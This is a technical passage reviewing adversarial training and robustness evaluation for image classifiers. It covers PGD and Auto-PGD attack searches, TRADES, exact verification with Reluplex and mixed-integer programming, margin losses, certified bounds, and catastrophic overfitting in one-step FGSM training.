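After each halving, the search continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack keeps its large initial step size for at least the first 22 steps. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128. The user chooses only the number of steps.

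The first condition detects the oscillation in the two-pixel example. A search that jumps back and forth across a peak raises the loss on about half of its steps, which is below the three-quarters threshold. Starting from zero with a step of 0.2, the search alternates between b = 0.1 and b = −0.1, and its best loss is 1.15. Halving the step and returning to the best point raises the best loss to 1.2, and further halvings raise it to 1.2125, 1.2156 and 1.2164, close to the true maximum of 1.2167.

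Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which that run leaves out. It makes each move by adding three quarters of the new step to one quarter of the previous move, then clips the result. When the new step exactly reverses the previous move, the two partly cancel and the search moves back only half as far.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which combined three step sizes with and without momentum, on their 43 infinity-norm networks. When all the attacks maximized the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 networks. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, slightly below the 54.84% left by the fixed-step version that did best most often. Most of the networks on which Auto-PGD was weaker had masked gradients, and a fixed step of 2ε worked best on them. Each step of that size moves every value to one of its limits, so the attack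 jumps between corners of the budget and depends less on misleading gradients nearby.

Training searches generally use a fixed step size. Gowal and colleagues, for example, train with ten equal steps but test with Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size during the search. A search that short provides little evidence of progress for adjusting the step size, and falling slightly short of the maximum loss matters less in training than in testing.

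### Climbing a divergence instead of the loss

PGD can climb any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the input. Most training searches use the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the correct label. TRADES separates accuracy from stability. Let p be the probabilities the network gives for the clean picture and q those for the perturbed one. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

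D(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. For each picture, TRADES lowers

cross-entropy at x + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(p, q)

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards a correct answer on the clean picture, and the second penalises the largest change in the answer that the search can find. The search ignores the label, so the second term can also use unlabelled pictures. If the network already misclassifies a picture, the TRADES search looks for a different answer, which may be the right one, whereas a cross-entropy search looks for a still worse answer.

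A TRADES search can't start exactly at x, because the perturbed and clean probabilities are identical there. The divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction in which to climb. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every input value before the first step. The noise is only about 3% of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but it is enough because the search uses only the signs of the gradient. Close to x, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, so its gradient is about Hδ. This gradient is tiny when δ is tiny, but its signs still give the direction for a full-sized step.

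The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On a larger network with β = 6, they reported 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had 47.0% accuracy under the same attack.

Most of that nine-point lead disappeared when Gowal and colleagues trained both methods with the same architecture and tested them with stronger attacks. Robust accuracy was then 51.9% for TRADES and 50.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues also swapped the two searches to separate the effect of the search from that of the training loss. With the TRADES loss, a search that climbed cross-entropy gave 52.8%, slightly better than the divergence search. With the ordinary loss, replacing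 the cross-entropy search with a divergence search lowered robust accuracy to 48.5%. The ordinary loss is high when the network misses the label, and a search that ignores the label may not find the perturbation that raises this loss most. When they added 500,000 unlabelled pictures, using labels assigned by a separate classifier, the divergence search did slightly better with the TRADES loss, at 59.5% compared with 59.0%. The advantage of TRADES thus seems to owe more to its training loss than to its search objective. Searches that climbed a margin between the scores did worse than cross-entropy in all four comparisons.

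### The experiments that established PGD training

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues set out to show that training on a multi-step search could make networks resist multi-step attacks. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of digits under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. After training on a 40-step search, it correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Accuracy fell sharply when the attack budget went slightly above 0.3, the budget used in training.

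The CIFAR-10 experiments used two residual networks, which are deep networks whose layers add corrections to their input. The second had layers ten times as wide as the first. Each was trained separately on clean pictures, FGSM pictures, and pictures from the seven-step search. The test budget was 8/255, and the PGD column gives accuracy under the 20-step attack.

| Training | Width | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
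|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | Normal | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Clean pictures | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Normal | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | Normal | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD-7 | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Only the networks trained on the multi-step search kept any useful accuracy under PGD. The FGSM-trained networks had excellent accuracy under FGSM but no resistance to PGD. The effect of the perturbations also depended heavily on which network they were computed on. Seven-step perturbations computed from the wide PGD-trained network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while those computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. Perturbations from a network trained only on clean images reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

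Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness needs a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, so a network that must give one answer throughout each box needs a more complicated boundary. Their MNIST experiments, which started with a tiny network of two and four filters and repeatedly doubled its size, support this. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every picture.

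The CIFAR-10 results are less clear-cut. Widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by almost eight points but robust accuracy by only about two. The effect on the training pictures was far larger. The average loss on their perturbed versions fell from 1.11 to 0.022, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct class. The seven-step attack could therefore barely raise the wide network's loss on its training pictures, yet the network misclassified more than half of the test pictures under attack. Researchers now call this robust overfitting. Gowal and colleagues limit it by running a 40-step attack on 1,024 held-out pictures throughout training and keeping the weights that score best.

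## How close does the search come to the true worst case?

Any perturbation that PGD returns lies within the budget, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Measuring the gap requires the true maximum, which exact solvers can compute for small networks. For larger networks, researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as how the results change when they restart the search many times or maximize a different objective.

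### Why exact search is hard

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive values through unchanged (the active state) and replaces negative values with zero (the inactive state). If no ReLU changed state, the class scores would be linear in the input, and finding the perturbation that most favours a particular wrong class would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, each with its own linear program.

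Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that no general shortcut is likely. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits makes a ReLU network's output meet given linear conditions. Nobody knows a method for any NP-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard problem of this kind, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether true-or-false variables can make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input x that should be 0 or 1, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and each clause becomes

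y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where the q's are the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With n clauses, the y's add up to n only if every clause is true.

The network must also rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, but the paper's construction for this step wrongly accepts some of them. It computes max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t) for a small number t and accepts any result from 0 to t, so it accepts x = 0.5, which gives 0. Subtracting x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) for each variable from the sum of the y's fixes this. The subtracted quantity equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x beyond it, so on this range it is zero only at 0 and 1. The output then reaches n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Each input can vary by up to 0.5 either way from 0.5, which is an infinity-norm budget, so finding the highest output of a ReLU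 network under such a budget is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

That result applies to the hardest possible networks, and trained networks can be much easier. Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, temporarily lets the inputs and outputs of ReLUs disagree, repairs the disagreements one by one, and tries both states of a unit only when it has to. It proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

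### Exact answers for small networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reached larger networks with a solver for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input v can range from l to u within the budget, with l below zero and u above it. Its output y and a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, obey

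y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal v. The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an easier linear program that allows everything the real network can do and more. If no perturbation changes the label in this easier problem, none does in the real network. Otherwise the solver picks one a, creates two branches with that a fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and continues with each.

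A ReLU needs no such variable if its input cannot change sign within the budget. One digit classifier had 48,064 ReLUs, of which only about 312 could change state for a typical picture at a budget of 0.1. Search time also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Of two networks with the same architecture, one took 3.5 seconds per digit and had 121 ReLUs that could change state, while the other, trained with PGD, took 136 seconds and had 546. Even at 3.5 seconds per digit, a batch of 128 would take about seven and a half minutes, so exact search is of little use inside a training loop.

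The solver determines whether any allowed perturbation changes the label, so it gives the exact robust accuracy but not the highest cross-entropy loss. The table compares the exact robust accuracy with accuracy under PGD. "Certified" training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, using a method explained at the end of this section. The last column covers only pictures that the network labels correctly but would mislabel under some allowed perturbation. It gives the share of these for which PGD found no such perturbation.

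| Training | Budget | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0.1 | 96.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 12% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 11% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 18% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 21% |
| MNIST, certified | 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 8/255 | 27.1% | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 18–23% |

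The gap on the PGD-trained network is only 0.7 points, but that network has just 400 ReLUs. For a PGD-trained convolutional network, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some digits and could only place robust accuracy between 92.8% and 95.8%. PGD gave 95.9%, so it overestimated robust accuracy by 0.1 to 3.1 points. There are no comparable figures here for the wide residual networks that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10.

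PGD rarely failed when a perturbation well below the budget could make the network misclassify a digit. Its success rate fell steeply for digits that needed nearly the whole budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only from starting points where following the loss uphill leads to a harmful perturbation, and that such points are rarer when all the harmful perturbations lie near the edge of the budget. They add that a network could look robust to PGD if training moved most of its adversarial examples to just inside that edge. Adversarial training does push harmful perturbations outwards, so it may unintentionally produce some of these hard cases.

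### What random restarts can show

The best-known argument that PGD is good enough comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. However, the final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of them but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

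Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist.

Even 100,000 random starts can miss a higher maximum in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches one only when 20 particular colour values start in the upper half of their ranges, wherever the other 3,052 start. About one random start in a million (1/2²⁰) meets this condition, so 100,000 starts would include none that do about nine times in ten. The experiment is good evidence that PGD's result is typical of what gradient searches find, but much weaker evidence about the true maximum.

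Similar losses can also lead to different outcomes, since a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the predicted label of a picture near the boundary between classes. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.2% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under a 100-step attack from one start. An outside tester, Marius Mosbach, used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He tested only 1,000 pictures, which leaves a sampling error of about 1.6 points, but the restarts probably account for most of the drop. More steps alone had lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Restarts still help on newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher attack success on four image collections with three random starts per picture.

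Restarts don't help if the gradients are misleading in the same way on every run, as they can be after one-step training. The MNIST network that withstood Euclidean PGD but not the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, shows that gradient searches can agree and still be wrong.

### When the search climbs the wrong quantity

A search can reach the highest cross-entropy loss in the budget and still fail to find a perturbation that changes the label. Take a problem with three classes and two possible perturbations:

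| Perturbation | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.73 | Wrong |

A search that maximizes cross-entropy picks A over B, even though only B changes the network's answer. With ten classes, a correct answer can have a loss of almost 2.30 if the probabilities are nearly equal, while a wrong answer can have a loss just above 0.69. Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the network is right.

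Cross-entropy also saturates when the network is very confident. Infinity-norm steps use only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient is harmless until rounding changes it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − p_y rounds to exactly zero once the correct score leads by about 17, which removes the part of the gradient that pushes the correct score down.

The margin loss avoids both problems:

margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

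The margin is positive exactly when the network scores a wrong class above the correct one. In the example it is −0.29 for A and +0.08 for B, so a margin search picks B. A targeted search tries to maximize z_t − z_y for one chosen wrong class t. The highest margin in the budget is the largest of these maxima over all wrong classes, so an exact search for each wrong class would find it. An ordinary margin search follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and may use its steps on a class that never overtakes the correct one. Targeted searches avoid this, but covering every wrong class takes nine searches on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

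AutoAttack's scale-free loss is a margin divided by a spread of the scores. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, write this difference of logits ratio (DLR) as

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity aimed to match the strength of targeted attacks with the compute of one untargeted run. Their hybrid attack computes its initial gradient from cross-entropy and then maximizes the DLR loss. A refined version first takes a few steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class. The results below come from Auto-PGD attacks on robust networks, with 100 steps, a single start and an infinity-norm budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks used the same 28-layer wide residual architecture.

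| Loss the attack climbs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Hybrid | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 215 s |
| Refined hybrid | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

The cross-entropy attack overestimated robust accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, compared with the targeted attack. On all twelve networks tested, the refined hybrid came within 0.7 points of the targeted attack. The reverse order, DLR first and then cross-entropy, was consistently weaker. The experiments covered only attacks on finished networks and did not test whether the hybrid would improve a ten-step search during training.

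In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) apply the objection to cross-entropy to training itself. The usual objective is a zero-sum game in which the search raises the same loss that the weight update lowers. Cross-entropy makes sense for the weight update because every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. Average cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore never below the share of mistakes, and lowering it eventually forces mistakes down. But the search can raise this upper bound without producing any mistakes. Robey and colleagues therefore have the search maximise the margin while the weights minimise cross-entropy at the perturbation found. If the network classifies the input correctly at the true margin maximum, it does so everywhere in the budget.

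Replacing cross-entropy with the margin in an ordinary ten-step search has worked badly, however. Gowal and colleagues trained a model this way with 500,000 extra images and measured 61.5% accuracy under a 40-step margin attack, but 55.2% under their full set of attacks. Training with a cross-entropy search gave the same 61.5% under the weaker attack and 58.4% under the stronger one. They took the larger drop as a sign of gradient masking. Their margin search was a single untargeted run, whereas Robey and colleagues argue for taking the best result over all the wrong classes, so the experiment is evidence against the single-run search but does not refute Robey and colleagues' argument.

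### Updating the weights at the perturbation found

Danskin's theorem, the justification for holding the perturbation fixed while the weights move, gives an exact slope for the worst-case loss. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss for one picture and let G(δ) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at perturbation δ. If the weights move in direction h, φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst-case perturbations δ of h·G(δ)

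When only one perturbation gives the highest loss, the gradient of φ is G at that perturbation, and moving against it lowers φ. If several perturbations tie, the formula uses the one whose loss rises fastest.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that, when several perturbations tie for the worst, moving the weights against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss φ. Their proof shows that φ rises when the weights move along that gradient. This does not imply that φ falls when they move the other way, because a different perturbation may become the worst. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the update raises φ however small the learning rate.

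For example, suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Moving the weights along −(1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation at a rate of 5 but raises it at the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss rises. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and moving against it lowers both losses at a rate of 1. Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, that combines gradients in this way. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as taking a finite set of adversarial examples and finding the best weighted average of their gradients.

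On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that, compared with PGD, their method improved robustness faster early in training and made training more stable. They also report that PGD still does better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network using averages over the batch. Many standard image classifiers have both, so the counterexample has not yet led to a better training method for them.

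Exact ties may be rare, but the restart experiment suggests that near-ties are common. If thousands of perturbations that are far apart have almost the same loss, an update that lowers the loss at one could raise it at another. The harm depends on whether the weight gradients at these perturbations conflict, which Mądry and colleagues did not measure in that experiment. Using new random starts in each epoch may reduce the problem by training the network on different maxima.

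*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a toy problem in which a perturbation that falls short of the maximum can leave the weight unchanged. Let the loss be max(0, θx)², with a weight θ = 1 and an input x between −1 and 1. The worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope with respect to θ is 2, so an update would reduce θ. At any negative x, the loss is zero and so are its slopes with respect to x and θ. A search that starts there has no gradient to follow, and the weight doesn't change even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

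Mądry and colleagues partly address the case where the search finds only a local maximum. A local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies there, and the update lowers the worst-case loss within that region if the maximum is unique. Training against an imperfect search can therefore make progress, but this argument gives no guarantee for the rest of the budget.

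### Bounding the worst case from above

Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that can overestimate the worst-case loss but never underestimate it. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of each input value under the budget and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The upper bound on a weighted sum uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight.

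These ranges are valid but often too wide. Suppose two units both compute x + 1 for an x between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up through the layers. Tighter calculations, including the linear programs that Tjeng and colleagues use, take longer.

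The ranges give an upper limit mᵢ on zᵢ − z_y for each wrong class. Cross-entropy can be written as log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes, and it rises with every one of these differences. Hence

loss at PGD's perturbation ≤ worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(mᵢ))

Adversarial training lowers the left side, while certified training lowers the right side. If every mᵢ is negative, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

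Tjeng and colleagues also report that the best earlier certificates guaranteed a robust accuracy of only 37.5% for the certified MNIST network at a budget of 0.4, and 84.6% for the small PGD-trained one. For both networks, the PGD figure was closer to the exact value than the certificate was, even though the first network had been trained specifically to make its certificate tight.

Training on a loose upper bound also greatly reduces accuracy. The certified CIFAR-10 network in the table above had 27.1% clean accuracy at 8/255, well below the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept under AutoAttack. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues still judged that certified guarantees did not match the measured robustness of adversarial training.

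Hybrid methods try to get some of both. One approach minimises a weighted average,

(1 − w)·(loss at the searched perturbation) + w·(upper bound)

where w = 0 gives adversarial training and w = 1 gives certified training. A small w keeps most of the training signal on a perturbation that really exists, while still rewarding weights that make the upper bound tighter. Another approach searches for a harmful perturbation first and then computes bounds only for a small box around it. The smaller box keeps the ranges narrow, but the result is no longer an upper bound for the whole budget, so a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

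## Why does training on a one-step search suddenly fail?

FGSM finds weaker perturbations than PGD does, but it needs only one search pass. For the first several epochs, training on FGSM perturbations also makes a network more resistant to PGD. Most of that resistance can then disappear within a hundred weight updates, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

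### The collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure in *Fast is better than free*. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Plain FGSM training ended with no robust accuracy, and so did a version that started at a random point and took a step of 16/255, which is long enough to move every colour value to the edge of the budget.

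| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Plain FGSM, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% |

The early-stopping rule measures PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and ends training when that accuracy drops. This preserves much of the robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points, partly because the network trains for less time.

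When one-step training fails, PGD accuracy falls to zero on both training and test pictures, unlike in robust overfitting, where the network still resists attacks on its training pictures. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run that failed around epoch 13. Accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test pictures just as test accuracy under PGD-10 plunged, because the network had overfitted to the weak attack. A different one-step attack, DF∞-1, produced the same failure, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

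### Label leaking and gradient masking

Signs of trouble appeared four years before the failure was named. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a large ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM pictures correctly more often than clean ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label, which the network can learn to use. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the perturbed picture correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. In an older MNIST network, only 79 labels in 10,000 leaked at a budget of 0.3, which explains why nobody had noticed the effect.

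Leaking stopped when the attack avoided the true label or took several steps. Kurakin and colleagues therefore trained on a one-step attack that pushes each picture towards the class the network assigns the lowest probability. This prevented leaking but did not make the network robust. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 74.5% under this attack and 3.0% under a multi-step version, compared with 1.8% under the multi-step version for a network with no adversarial training.

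Information about the label can't be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack never uses true labels. It also observes that a step in the attack direction can lower the loss. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues linked one-step training to gradient masking in the same year. On MNIST, *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) found that the attack works at first but later stops producing harmful perturbations, so the network ends up training on images that aren't adversarial. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted FGSM but not PGD, fit the same description.

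### How an attack can lower the loss

In the two-pixel example with strong curvature, where the loss is 1 + 2a + b − 40b², FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1 and arrives at

1 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.9

This is below the clean loss of 1, although the true maximum is about 1.206. PGD with a step size of 0.04 reaches 1.2 in four steps.

Now suppose training can change the curvature k. FGSM finds a loss of 1.3 − 0.01k, while the true maximum (for k of at least 5) is 1.2 + 1/(4k). Raising k from 15 to 40 lowers the FGSM loss from 1.15 to 0.9, but lowers the true maximum only from 1.217 to 1.206. The clean loss stays at 1. Training on FGSM therefore strongly rewards curvature that adds almost no robustness. At k = 15, a small increase in k lowers the FGSM loss nine times as much as it lowers the true maximum.

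A larger budget makes this easier. FGSM lowers the loss whenever the budget ε exceeds 3/k, or 0.075 when k = 40. At a budget of 0.05, FGSM still raises the same curved loss, to 1.05. This agrees with experience on CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM training tends to work at 4/255 and collapse at 8/255.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed pictures where a search meant to raise the loss has lowered it. The FGSM point in the two-pixel example is one. Lin found abnormal examples in the epoch before a one-step method collapsed at 16/255, and proposes that the collapse is fast because of a feedback loop in which training on a few abnormal examples distorts the boundary between classes, and the distortion turns more pictures into abnormal examples.

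Lin's remedy, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage such examples from forming. The penalty depends on how many there are and how much the network's outputs change between the clean and perturbed images. In Lin's experiments, suppressing abnormal examples prevented the collapse.

On benchmarks, however, adding AAER to N-FGSM gave lower AutoAttack accuracy than N-FGSM alone, according to Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. N-FGSM is a one-step method that adds random noise before the step. The combination scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.8% and 24.9% for N-FGSM alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset of scaled-down ImageNet pictures, N-FGSM scored 18.8% and the combination averaged 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which suggests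 that some runs collapsed.

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM training fails because the network sees only corners of the budget. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, describe later experiments that ruled this out. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved multi-step perturbations to the corners, and training on them did not collapse. The pair suggested instead that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter on average, but de Jorge and colleagues then prevented the collapse with longer ones. The two-pixel example is misleading on this point because all four of its corners have a loss below 1 when k = 40, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners for a better search to choose from.

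### The collapse at close range

Most training logs record robust accuracy once per epoch, which is too seldom to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Alongside the current weights w, Pan saved a moving average w̄, which training updates after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

This average mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so batches, so a sudden change in w takes time to affect it. The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. The table compares the last copy of the weights saved before the collapse with the next one saved, and gives the range for the averaged weights over the whole collapse.

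| Measure | Before | 100 batches later | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

At a cosine of zero, the FGSM and PGD attacks are at right angles, so FGSM no longer approximates PGD. Pan had to recompute the batch normalisation statistics before testing the averaged weights, because the averaged network does no better than chance with the old ones.

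More frequent measurements showed a short warning period, with the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. The drop took about 75 batches. Accuracy under a three-step attack meanwhile rose to 86%, so testing with an attack slightly stronger than FGSM would have made the network look highly robust while PGD-10 was succeeding against it.

Of the validation pictures that were robust at the start, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median. These early failures had smaller margins between the correct class and its nearest rival, and pictures failed in a similar order in a separately trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48). *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) tested ATTA, another fast training method, at a budget of 12/255 with large steps. Training collapsed on subsets of pictures with large input gradients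 but not on subsets with small ones. This is consistent with the smaller margins of the early failures, because confident correct answers have small cross-entropy gradients.

### Does the training loss register the change?

To find out what training gains from the collapse, Pan measured the loss along the straight path from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), for t from 0 to 1

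Pan recomputed the attack at every point on twelve such paths, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% of its level along any path. On the six later paths, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value, with a sharp bend about 60 to 80% of the way along. The training loss was no better at the collapsed end than at the averaged end.

Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss. The loss gradient therefore does not bring them back. In the two-pixel example, by contrast, bending the surface clearly lowers the training loss.

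However, the measurement does not rule out a reward for collapsing. The paths start at averaged weights, which often have a lower loss than the noisy weights they average, so an improvement from the last healthy weights to the first collapsed ones might not show. The percentage may also understate the change. The training protocol smooths its labels by 0.4, which gives part of the target probability to wrong classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a perfect fit on ten classes still has a loss of about 1.44, while a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a variation of 7.5% would cover about a sixth of the range between those two values.

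Pan's informal argument for why averaging resists the drift also has a gap. It makes two incompatible assumptions about the displacement, that it is stationary, meaning its typical size stays the same over time, and that its squared size grows in proportion to the number of steps T, as in a random walk. The plain average of a random walk also drifts, and its squared size at the end is one third of the walk's. The experimental evidence is stronger but mixed. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the averaged weights never collapsed in seven runs and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs late in the other four. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs, 1 to 29 epochs late.

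### Resetting to the averaged weights

After each epoch, Pan's remedy measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out pictures and replaces the current weights with the averaged ones if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value. At least three epochs must pass between resets, and a run may have at most five. The 8-point threshold lies between the falls seen in healthy runs, which never exceeded 6.5 points, and those that began every observed collapse, which were at least 9.6 points.

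The reset requires no extra passes, because the benchmark already makes the PGD measurement to choose its final weights. The underlying training method requires more computation than plain FGSM. It learns labels from clean pictures and penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and perturbed pictures, which takes three forward passes per step. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest of the faster methods and about 2 for PGD training.

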